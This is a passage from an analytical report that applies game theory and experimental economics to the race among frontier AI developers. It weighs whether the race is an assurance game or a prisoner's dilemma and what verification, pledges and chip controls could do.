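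The source of the doubt also matters. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their model with one in which each hunter may separately come across a hare. In the second model, cooperation can last as long as the chance that nobody else has found a hare is at least x, the same calculation as in the table. With a threshold of two-thirds, five developers could still cooperate even if each had a 9 percent chance of giving in to some private temptation. If they were instead unsure about a payoff common to them all, they would race. AI developers have both kinds of doubt, since they are unsure how dangerous the technology is and unsure about each other's investors.

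*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that private doubts can spread too. In its model, two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A state that builds pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains a small amount μ if the other state doesn't build. A state that holds back while the other builds loses d. A state faces an assurance game if its c is greater than μ. If its c is less than μ, it is a committed aggressor and builds whatever the other state does.

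Suppose d = 10, μ = 0.1, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1.25 percent of states are then committed aggressors. But a state with a cost of 0.2, which would rather not build the weapon, builds it to avoid even a 1.25 percent risk of losing 10. States like this one raise the risk to 2.8 percent, which makes states with costs of up to 0.38 build as well. The risk reaches 10 percent after four rounds of this reasoning, 50 percent after ten and 100 percent after fourteen. In the only equilibrium, every state builds, even one with a cost of 8.

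Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the chance that a state's cost is c or less, the condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c. Whatever a state's own cost, the risk from states with costs no higher than its own must be enough to make it build. If the other 98.75 percent of states all had costs of at least 4 instead, the aggressors would be just as common, but no other state would be close enough to indifference for them to push it into building. A few reckless AI developers are therefore much more damaging if many others are nearly indifferent between racing and restraint.

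The spiral also can't start if everybody knows one side's preferences. In the example, if B's cost is known to be above about 0.22, A knows that B will accept the small risk that A is an aggressor. A then has nothing to fear from B, so there is an equilibrium in which B holds back, and A does too unless it is an aggressor. So with only two developers, it may be enough for one to make itself transparent.

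### When a promise proves nothing

Talk can also stop the spiral in Baliga and Sjöström's model, even though it is free and binds nobody. A scheme in which peaceful states say they are doves and the others say they are hawks fails, because an aggressor would say it was a dove. In the scheme that works, states in the middle, which aren't aggressors but frighten easily, say they are hawks, while the mildest states and the aggressors say they are doves. If both states say they are hawks, both hold back. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both build. If both say they are doves, only an aggressor builds.

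A state in the middle has reason to admit what it is, because it cares most about matching the other side. After saying "hawk", it knows exactly what the other side will do. Once the middle states no longer call themselves doves, the mild states that still do can trust one another, because the middle states no longer link them to the aggressors. The chance of an arms race approaches zero as aggressors become rarer. But the scheme requires both sides to understand an odd code, and there is always another equilibrium in which nobody believes any message. In a true prisoner's dilemma, talk does not help.

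A mild state can still be fooled by a rival that only pretends to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who never intended to respect the 1935 naval accord limiting Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) sets out the general case for distrusting such promises, which the game theorist Robert Aumann made in 1990. Two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to play safe gets 1 more if the other cooperates, so even that player would promise to cooperate. This argument led Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance.

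Calls for a slowdown face the same difficulty. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing. Neither the appeal nor its timing is enough to show whether the company was sincere.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann's argument depends on when the speaker decides. Aumann is right if the player has already chosen to play safe. But if the player speaks before choosing, and expects the listener to believe the promise, then keeping it is the better choice, by 9 to 8. A frontier developer is somewhere in between, because it may have already ordered the chips for its next two training runs when its chief executive gives a speech about restraint.

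Another reply is to do something that a dishonest player wouldn't do. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy players will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A signal doesn't reassure just because it is costly. Suppose the payoffs are in billions of dollars, and B can persuade A to show restraint by giving money away. If B is an honest player of the assurance game, persuading A raises B's payoff from 2 to 4, so B would give away up to $2 billion. If B is really playing the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, persuading A raises B's payoff from 2 to 5, so B would give away up to $3 billion and could outbid an honest developer.

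B needs a signal that costs more for a developer that plans to race. Suppose B opens its laboratories to inspectors, which costs $0.5 billion in lost confidentiality if it restrains but $3.5 billion in lost secrecy if it races. A developer that plans to restrain ends up with 3.5, which is better than 2. One that plans to race ends up with 1.5, which is worse, so it doesn't open its laboratories. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* used laboratory experiments based on Kydd's model and found strong support for the predicted direction of such effects.

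### Evidence and penalties

A hesitant developer can reach its threshold for restraint if it becomes more confident in its rivals or if the threshold falls. Suppose A thinks each of four rivals is 80 percent likely to restrain, which gives a 41 percent chance that all four will. An audit that raised each figure to 95 percent would bring that chance to 81 percent, above the threshold of two-thirds. A fine of 1 on any developer that races would instead lower the threshold to one-third, so 41 percent would be enough even though A had learned nothing more about its rivals.

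The two also work together. If five developers reason like the players in van Damme and Carlsson's model, they choose restraint when the fine is above 1.4, which is less than the 2 needed to make trust unnecessary.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, only a penalty would help. In a continuing race, an audit also works partly as a penalty, because it lets rivals discover secret racing and respond to it sooner.

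More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The letter didn't yet ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026). Building the tools first makes sense in an assurance game, where a developer that slows down before it can check on its rivals risks the worst payoff.

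### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to accept evaluators whether or not its rivals do, and called on governments to require other frontier developers to accept them too.

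Evaluators can see that developers are racing before customers or rivals see a new model. Letting evaluators in is also closer to Kydd's kind of signal than a speech is, because a developer with a secret project has more to lose by it than one without. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, openness on one side can be enough, so a company that opens up first isn't necessarily wasting its time.

But that result requires rivals to know what a developer *wants*, and evaluators mostly see what it does. A company may be going slowly this year because it is short of chips. Evaluators also can't see into a company that keeps them out, or into a project that their host runs somewhere else. And a confidential finding reassures only the evaluator. To reassure the other developers it has to reach them, preferably in public, so that each knows the rest have seen it too. Publishing enough to convince a rival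 without giving away anything the rival could use is difficult, and a company that can end the arrangement at will has some influence over what its evaluators say. (Ending it would at least be a warning.)

### Counting the computing power

Another approach is to check how a developer uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, sort it by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without pacing and 20 percent with it.

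This gives rivals a number, which helps because a broken promise to stay under 20 percent is easier to prove than a broken promise to "take adequate time."

Sorting the research is difficult to police, because a company could label capabilities research as safety research or do it on computers outside the scheme. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the work that the company says doesn't advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10 percent of that work were mislabeled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If 2 percent were, the chance would be 45 percent, though a new sample every two weeks would soon turn one up. Somebody would still have to recognize the mislabeled project, which is hard because many experiments serve both safety and capabilities,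 and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary crisply.

They judge their basic method too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think it could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company reporting 20 percent could be using 26. The hidden 6 percent would be a lot of research, but the company's total would still be far below the 66 percent it would use in an open race. An imperfect audit can still be useful if the research it misses isn't worth racing for.

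Dean and Larsen also want companies to be liable for false reports. A developer would be fined for lying but could still race openly without a penalty. The fine would not change the assurance threshold, but it would make reports more believable. This directly answers Aumann's objection, because only false reports would be fined. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

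### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, published a report on whether the world could pause AI development for at least ten years. Its central assumption, quoted in Weinberg (2026), *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, is that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect a defection reasonably soon. The group therefore starts from an assurance game and asks whether anything could supply the assurance.

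Its answer is for factories to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Over time, the new chips would replace most or all of the old ones. Even a government that seized a warehouse of the new chips couldn't practically use them to train a new frontier model.

The case for feasibility depends on scale. Nobody could detect one person training a small model on one computer, but the report estimates that significantly advancing the frontier would take a large fraction of the world's computing power for months or years. Making new training chips in secret would also be extremely hard, because the supply chain has several chokepoints. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, agrees that a pause should target the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature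 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

This limits what a rival can do, whereas an evaluator can only report that the rival is racing. A rival without training chips can't race until it gets some, and the others would have time to notice. The most dangerous period would be the beginning, when the old chips still existed and each government would have to trust the others' count of them. The estimate of what an evader would need also assumes no unforeseen breakthrough in training methods. If researchers found a way to train frontier models with a hundredth of the chips, inspectors would have to find a stockpile a hundred times smaller.

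A hardwired pause is also much stricter than pacing. A leader who wanted AI to advance more slowly might still refuse a decade-long pause. The assumption that leaders are willing to pause is therefore strong, and the report doesn't try to show that it's true.

### Contracts that wait for a quorum

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers pay only if the project reaches its target. If too few developers signed the pledge by the deadline, none of them would be bound by it.

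Suppose A and B can sign such a contract and a court will enforce it. If both sign, both get R. If A signs and B doesn't, A is free to race and gets P. If A refuses to sign, it gets P whatever B does. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and A no longer risks getting S. This is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because R is better than P in both. We therefore can't tell from a signature which of the two games a developer is in, but a refusal suggests either that the developer prefers a race to mutual restraint, as in deadlock, or that it doesn't trust the court.

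With more developers, somebody has to set the quorum, the number of signatures the contract needs to take effect. If five developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and the quorum is four, each would like to be the one that doesn't sign. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but gives every developer a veto. In an assurance game a lower quorum is safer, because nobody wants to race while the others hold back.

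A developer that expects the contract to fail may not bother to sign, and if all five think this way, the contract will fail. The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested paying those who signed if the quorum isn't met, so that signing is better even for a developer that expects failure. A government could make this offer to AI developers, and it would pay nothing if everyone signed.

An assurance contract can get the developers to agree, but it can't show whether they are keeping the agreement. They would still need evaluators or audits for that, and a court to enforce the contract, since without enforcement a signature is just the kind of promise that Aumann distrusted. American developers might face legal obstacles, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies would need government support. No court has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so a contract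 between them would have to rely on what each could verify and on how each would respond to a breach.

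## How do people play these games in experiments?

Theory can't determine which of an assurance game's two equilibria people will reach, so economists have paid people to play such games and observed their choices. More recently, researchers have also had people play games that model an AI race.

### A crowd and a pair with the same payoffs

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played an assurance game with seven choices instead of two. In each round, every player picked an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the *lowest* effort anyone in the group had picked, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each player got $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1. Someone who picked 7 while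 another player picked 1 got only $0.10.

Free-riding doesn't pay in this game. If all the others pick 7, a player who picks 6 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the group's lowest effort has dropped. The groups still failed to sustain high effort. Their first choices varied widely, and *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72 percent of the subjects fell to the lowest effort within ten rounds.

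Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent of subjects reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round.

The assurance threshold explains part of the difference. For a player choosing only between 7 and 1, the threshold is a 50 percent chance that everyone else chooses 7. To reach it, the player must be 50 percent sure of a single partner, but more than 95 percent sure of each of 15 others who choose independently.

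But fixed and reshuffled pairs have the same threshold, so something else must explain the difference between them. A player with a permanent partner can pick 7, take a loss for a round or two, and hope the partner follows. Crawford thinks only subjects in the fixed pairs chose partly to influence what others would do next.

Groups also behave differently when one person can't ruin the result. In experiments published in 1991, the same three economists paid groups of nine according to the group's *median* effort and how close each player came to it. Up to four players could now choose a lower effort without pulling the median down from 7. With a few minor exceptions, the groups settled within ten rounds at the median of their first round. If an agreement among AI developers could survive one or two holdouts, its opening months might matter a great deal.

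Experimenters have built large, fully cooperative groups by starting with a few people and gradually adding newcomers who knew the group's record. When newcomers didn't know the record, coordination failed.

### What a promise is worth

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let players make non-binding announcements of their intentions before they chose. In one two-player assurance game, both players cooperated 0 percent of the time without messages, 53 percent when one player could send a message and 91 percent when both could, according to Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* A likely reason two-way messages worked better is that when only one player can send a message, that player gets no reassurance in return.

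In that game the safe choice gives the same payoff whatever the other player does (T = P), so a player who plans to play safe has no reason to lie. Aumann's objection to promises applies only when T is greater than P. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested both cases in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), with 160 subjects at the University of Manchester. In each session, 20 people played ten rounds, with a different opponent each round. Half the sessions allowed two-way messages.

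| | T = P | T > P |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperate, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| One cooperates alone, without messages | 30% | 27% |
| One cooperates alone, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Players who cooperate after both promised to | over 96% | under 50% |

Subjects made about as many promises in the second game as in the first, but they broke most of them in the second. Messages still raised cooperation in that game, but they also raised the share of rounds in which one player cooperated alone and got the worst payoff, from about a quarter to nearly half. In the usual models of the AI race, T is greater than P, so the right-hand column is the closer comparison for a chief executive's promise to slow down.

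Some other experiments found more benefit from communication. Ellingsen and Östling report that Charness found 86 percent coordination on the better equilibrium with one-way messages, despite Aumann's objection. Burton, Loomes and Sefton found 52 percent with one-way messages and only 34 percent with two-way messages, whereas Cooper and colleagues found more coordination with two-way messages. Results also varied a lot between sessions of the same experiment, apparently because early rounds influenced later ones. Given this variation, no single percentage is a reliable forecast.

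The evidence is more consistent for larger groups playing the lowest-effort game. Communication can get even these groups to coordinate on high effort, but the experimental economists Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber say the amount required is extreme: every player has to send a message, and everyone has to know what all the messages were. Speeches by two or three heads of AI companies would fall well short of that.

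Players can also judge each other by how they have acted before. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared the effects of messages and of information about a partner's past choices in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and a game of chicken. Both made cooperation more likely, but which worked better depended on the game.

### When people turn one game into the other

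Experimenters control how much money each outcome pays, but not how much players value that outcome. Ellingsen and Östling warn that researchers often treat the two as the same. As in the savings example, a prisoner's dilemma in money may be an assurance game for people with a strong enough dislike of cheating a cooperative partner. Economists call such people conditional cooperators.

Copying the other player's last move is among the most common strategies that researchers infer from experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside always cooperating and always defecting. This copying doesn't prove much about motives, since a selfish player also has reason to cooperate while the other can still retaliate.

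Better evidence comes from a prisoner's dilemma that lasts only two rounds. Pairs earn the most when the experimenter puts about a third of the money at stake in the first round and two-thirds in the second. If both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other, the known ending should rule out cooperation in both rounds, however the stakes are divided. The division likely matters because some players will cooperate if they are confident enough in their partner, and a low-stakes first round lets them find out whether they can trust that partner.

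A company has no conscience to make it a conditional cooperator, though its executives may have one. The benefit of starting small may still apply to developers, because a developer can learn something about its rivals from a short, limited slowdown without risking its own survival.

### An AI race for about a pound

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the experiment closest to this report's subject. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research studies, and 340 finished. Each played the head of a company racing against one other person's company. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development and then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

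The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the experiment, and it was multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe. A loser faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from the individual rounds.

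Each round by itself is a deadlock, but the race as a whole may not be, because of the risk of a setback. Two players who always choose safe can expect 59 points each, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always choose unsafe can expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is better when p is above about 13 percent. The table treats the whole race as a single choice between always safe and always unsafe.

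| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game (q* ≈ 68%) | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game (q* ≈ 3%) | 56% |

None of the three versions is a prisoner's dilemma, which would require a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent. The experiment did not test that range.

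Real subjects could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which makes safety harder to sustain. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. Even with the maximum risk at 90 percent, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. So always playing safe is never an equilibrium once players can copy each other's moves.

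Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria when players can also open with either choice and then copy the rival. In equilibrium, both players race throughout at 10 and 60 percent, and both play safe throughout at 90 percent. But subjects chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent.

That was the comparison the experimenters had registered in advance, and it showed no effect. They added the version with a 10 percent risk later. Subjects made unsafe choices more often in that version, but the three versions were run one after another, and the mix of subjects changed. South Africans made up 69 percent of the subjects at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk. After the experimenters adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

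The subjects' general willingness to take risks didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each had picked one of six options, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier options were no more likely to develop unsafely.

### Ahead, behind and provoked

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the round before. In one of the main analyses, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 70 percent. Players would behave this way if they were trying to match each other in an assurance game, or if they were punishing each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

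Some of the effect may come from pairs of two reckless people, whose unsafe choices would predict each other's without either responding to the other. When the experimenters allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance. This adjustment may remove too much, since two players can become reckless by provoking each other.

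The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round where both players chose safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a round where both chose unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and the leader was slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. An analysis that didn't separate these situations also found slightly more unsafe play among players who were ahead.

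A laggard who expects to lose the race may well take more risks, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. But the data fit another description at least as well: players who had been playing safely became less safe if they were behind, while leaders who had got ahead by taking risks kept taking them. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

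The setback also differs from an AI catastrophe because it hits only a player who wins or ties, whereas a catastrophe might kill everyone, including whoever comes second. In the experiment, a player can therefore do better by losing to a reckless rival. At 90 percent risk, for example, a player who starts safe against a rival who always races, and then copies the rival's every move, finishes half a step behind after nine rounds with 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

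### Races with governments in them

Before this experiment, most of the evidence about how people behave in an AI race came from role-playing. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compiles the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

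The companies usually ended up racing each other. Players running companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. The companies usually cooperated only when a government set up a public-private partnership or nationalized them. Even after agreeing to slow down, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Teams stole model weights or algorithmic secrets in nearly every game. When a race split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

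These games include much that laboratory experiments leave out, such as espionage, elections and the dependence of companies on their governments. But they are weak evidence about which game developers are in. The designers set up a race to teach people about its dangers, and the facilitators reported general impressions rather than counting choices. A player who signs an agreement and then cheats might have wanted to win all along, or might have expected the others to cheat first. The facilitators did come away more worried about a race, especially about war between states.

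### From subjects to companies

Experiments in which students and online workers play for a few pounds can't show how likely OpenAI or Google DeepMind is to keep a promise. Differences between conditions within an experiment are more likely to hold outside it than the exact percentages are. If players facing the same payoffs cooperate in fixed pairs but stop cooperating in groups of fifteen, the number of players whose restraint is essential probably matters outside the laboratory too.

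Companies have some advantages over the subjects. There are only a few frontier developers, they face one another year after year, and their executives can talk as much as competition law allows. Their boards can spend weeks on a decision, while subjects in the AI race experiment had two minutes. The subjects seem to have ignored the difference between a 60 percent and a 90 percent risk, which a board might notice. But a board would have to estimate the risk itself, whereas the subjects were shown theirs on a screen.

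Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for companies than for the players in these experiments, who learned after every round what the others had chosen, or at least the lowest effort in the group. Developers learn of each other's progress late, so the results from fixed pairs probably make matching look easier than it would be for them.

AI developers face pressure from investors that the subjects in these experiments did not. An undergraduate who picked 7 and lost 60 cents could try again in the next round, but a chief executive who fell a year behind a competitor might lose the job. The possible gains and losses are also much larger for developers, and it isn't obvious whether the larger prize or the larger disaster would influence them more.

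Developers also have a history of racing, and the 1990 experiment offers some guidance on how that might affect cooperation. After their groups had collapsed to the lowest effort, Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, so that picking 7 could never reduce a subject's payoff. By the fifth round, 96 percent were picking it. When the cost was restored, 84 percent returned to the lowest effort within five rounds. Near-perfect cooperation had not created enough trust to outlast the change in payoffs. Cooperation between developers could collapse the same way if one government subsidized restraint and a later one withdrew the subsidy. Yet the subjects who did so well in fixed pairs had already been through both collapses, so a bad record in a large group didn't stop them from cooperating with one partner they could get to know.

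## Which game do developers' words and conduct suggest?

The subjects in these experiments knew what every outcome would pay them. Nobody has a similar list of payoffs for a frontier developer, so outsiders have to infer them from what the developer says and does. They first have to decide what the payoffs should measure.

### Profits, wishes and duties

A developer's payoffs could stand for its profits, for what the people running it want all things considered, or for what they ought to want. Depending on the choice, the same company can be in any of three different games. Suppose two developers' profits are R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and that racing also harms the public by 10 units if one developer races and by 15 if both do. The table shows a developer's payoffs when it gives that harm no weight, a fifth of the weight it gives its own profits, or equal weight.

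| Weight on public harm | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −2 | Assurance game (q* = 50%) |
| 1 | 4 | −5 | −13 | −10 | Harmony game |

The technology, the market and the danger are the same in every row. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a weight of 0.1 and an assurance game from there up to 0.4. Two people can therefore agree on all three conditions and still disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, if one is thinking of shareholders and the other of a chief executive with a conscience.

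In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore defended a strict version of the view that payoffs cover everything a player wants. He treated payoffs as revealed preferences, which record what the player would choose. On this view, if A would restrain on learning that B had restrained, then A's payoff from mutual restraint (R) was already higher than its payoff from racing while B restrains (T), and A was never in a prisoner's dilemma. It is then true by definition that a rational player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

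This definition is tidy, but it makes the role of morality hard to see. Suppose a developer would match a rival's restraint only because it thinks racing would be unfair to the rival. Binmore would record that R exceeds T and call the game an assurance game. Someone might then say the developer holds back because it is in an assurance game, but it is in that game only because of its belief about fairness. The model can't show what morality adds because the payoffs already reflect it. Sen's rankings of preferences avoid this problem by separating a person's actual preferences from those the person thinks it would be better to have.

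Greed causes a second difficulty. If a developer owes less restraint in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game, a company could reduce what it owes by caring less about the public, since moving from the second row of the table to the first would change its game. That can't be right, because people still owe a debt after they stop caring about the creditor.

Binmore's payoffs are suited to predicting what a developer will do and how large a penalty would change its mind. To judge what it owes, we need payoffs that don't depend on how much it cares about other people. These would cover its own stakes, such as its revenue and the survival of the business, and list the harm to everyone else separately. A developer that would go bankrupt if it alone held back can point to that cost whatever its motives are, but one that would hold back if it cared more about the public has no comparable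 excuse.

Even when used only for prediction, revealed preference requires observing the relevant choices. The two games differ in what a developer does when its rivals hold back, which has rarely happened. When a developer races against rivals that are also racing, its choice reflects both what it wants and what it believes. It may prefer to race whatever they do, or it may doubt that they would stop if it did.

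### What would count as evidence?

Most of what a developer says and does in a race fits both games.

| Conduct | In a prisoner's dilemma | In an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | Yes | Yes |
| Calls on everyone to slow down | Yes | Yes |
| Supports a law that slows everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts checks that would expose secret racing | Only if it can evade them, or expects punishment to keep it in line anyway | Yes, if they cost less than mutual restraint is worth |
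| Holds back when it knows that its rivals are | Only for fear of retaliation or a penalty | Yes |

Support for regulation, in the third row, is evidence only against deadlock. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also vote for a law that binds everybody, like the savers in Sen's isolation paradox. People get this row wrong most often because such support seems like a sign of good faith.

It is better evidence if a developer accepts checks that would burden a secret racer more than a developer that isn't racing, and better still if it matches a rival's restraint. Even matching can mislead when rivals can retaliate, because the developer may be holding back only to avoid retaliation. The most convincing evidence would be a developer that held back when its rivals did, even though they could not have punished it for racing.

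### Promises up to the summer of 2026

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

Taken literally, this describes a developer that would rather come second to a careful rival than race it to the finish. That is S > P, as in a harmony game, although only toward rivals that OpenAI considered careful. But OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise in 2018, when no project was close to building AGI, and it would itself decide which rivals qualified. The promise is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted then, and even weaker evidence of what it wants now.

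Anthropic had made a different kind of promise, to halt its own development if conditions became dangerous, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Quartz, citing a Bloomberg report, said the company's explanation was that regulators had come to emphasize national competitiveness over precaution. A developer that cared most about matching its rivals would drop such a promise once it lost hope that they would stop too, but so would a developer that had never wanted to stop. The change does count against the idea that Anthropic was in a harmony game, in which it would have paused alone. It also gives rivals a reason to discount later promises that the company can revise by itself.

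In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a way for developers to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. They wanted several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had too. They declined to call for Anthropic to pause alone, arguing that this would change who led the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needed.

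This sounds like a developer in an assurance game asking for assurance. But the post also warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that continued while others paused could take the lead. This describes a high T, and nothing in the reasoning exempts Anthropic. The most natural reading is that secret racing would turn a joint pause back into a prisoner's dilemma, while a pause that everyone could verify might hold. A company with either set of preferences could therefore sincerely want verification.

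The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by laboratory employees, whose payoffs differ from their employers'. Its 1,171 listed signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, noted that senior executives at competing companies had signed. IFP, a think tank, later put the total at over 1,300.

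The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That means P exceeds S, which is true in both games. They didn't say whether their companies would race if the others slowed down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. This is a better reason to value it, since such common knowledge has some value in an assurance game even if nobody has promised anything. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

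### Nine hours in September

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when other AI leaders replied. Within an hour, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Early in the afternoon, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

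All the replies were easy to make, but some were easier than others. Musk replied in three words and added no commitment. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Signing such a letter may therefore predict little about what a developer will do.

Altman went further. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Two days later, he acknowledged that the shift toward safety would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to keep confidence in American companies (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support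 for 'Pacing' AI Development*). On September 15, he said he would not make a slowdown depend on legislation, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*).

A postponed share sale is a real cost if the company would otherwise have gone ahead, though companies postpone share sales for many reasons. The matching offer on evaluators is more interesting because Anthropic moved first without demanding anything in return, and OpenAI said within hours that it would follow, as players of an assurance game would. However, OpenAI offered to match openness to inspection, and neither company had yet shown restraint by slowing down.

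The table separates what Anthropic would do alone under Amodei's plan from what it would do with others. It also includes the steps he announced in November.

| Measure | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | No |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies | Yes, on the other developers and on government support |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Yes, on those governments and on ways to verify what they do |
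| A delay of at least six weeks to the next model's main training run | No |
| A trial 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | No |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers | Yes, on a law |

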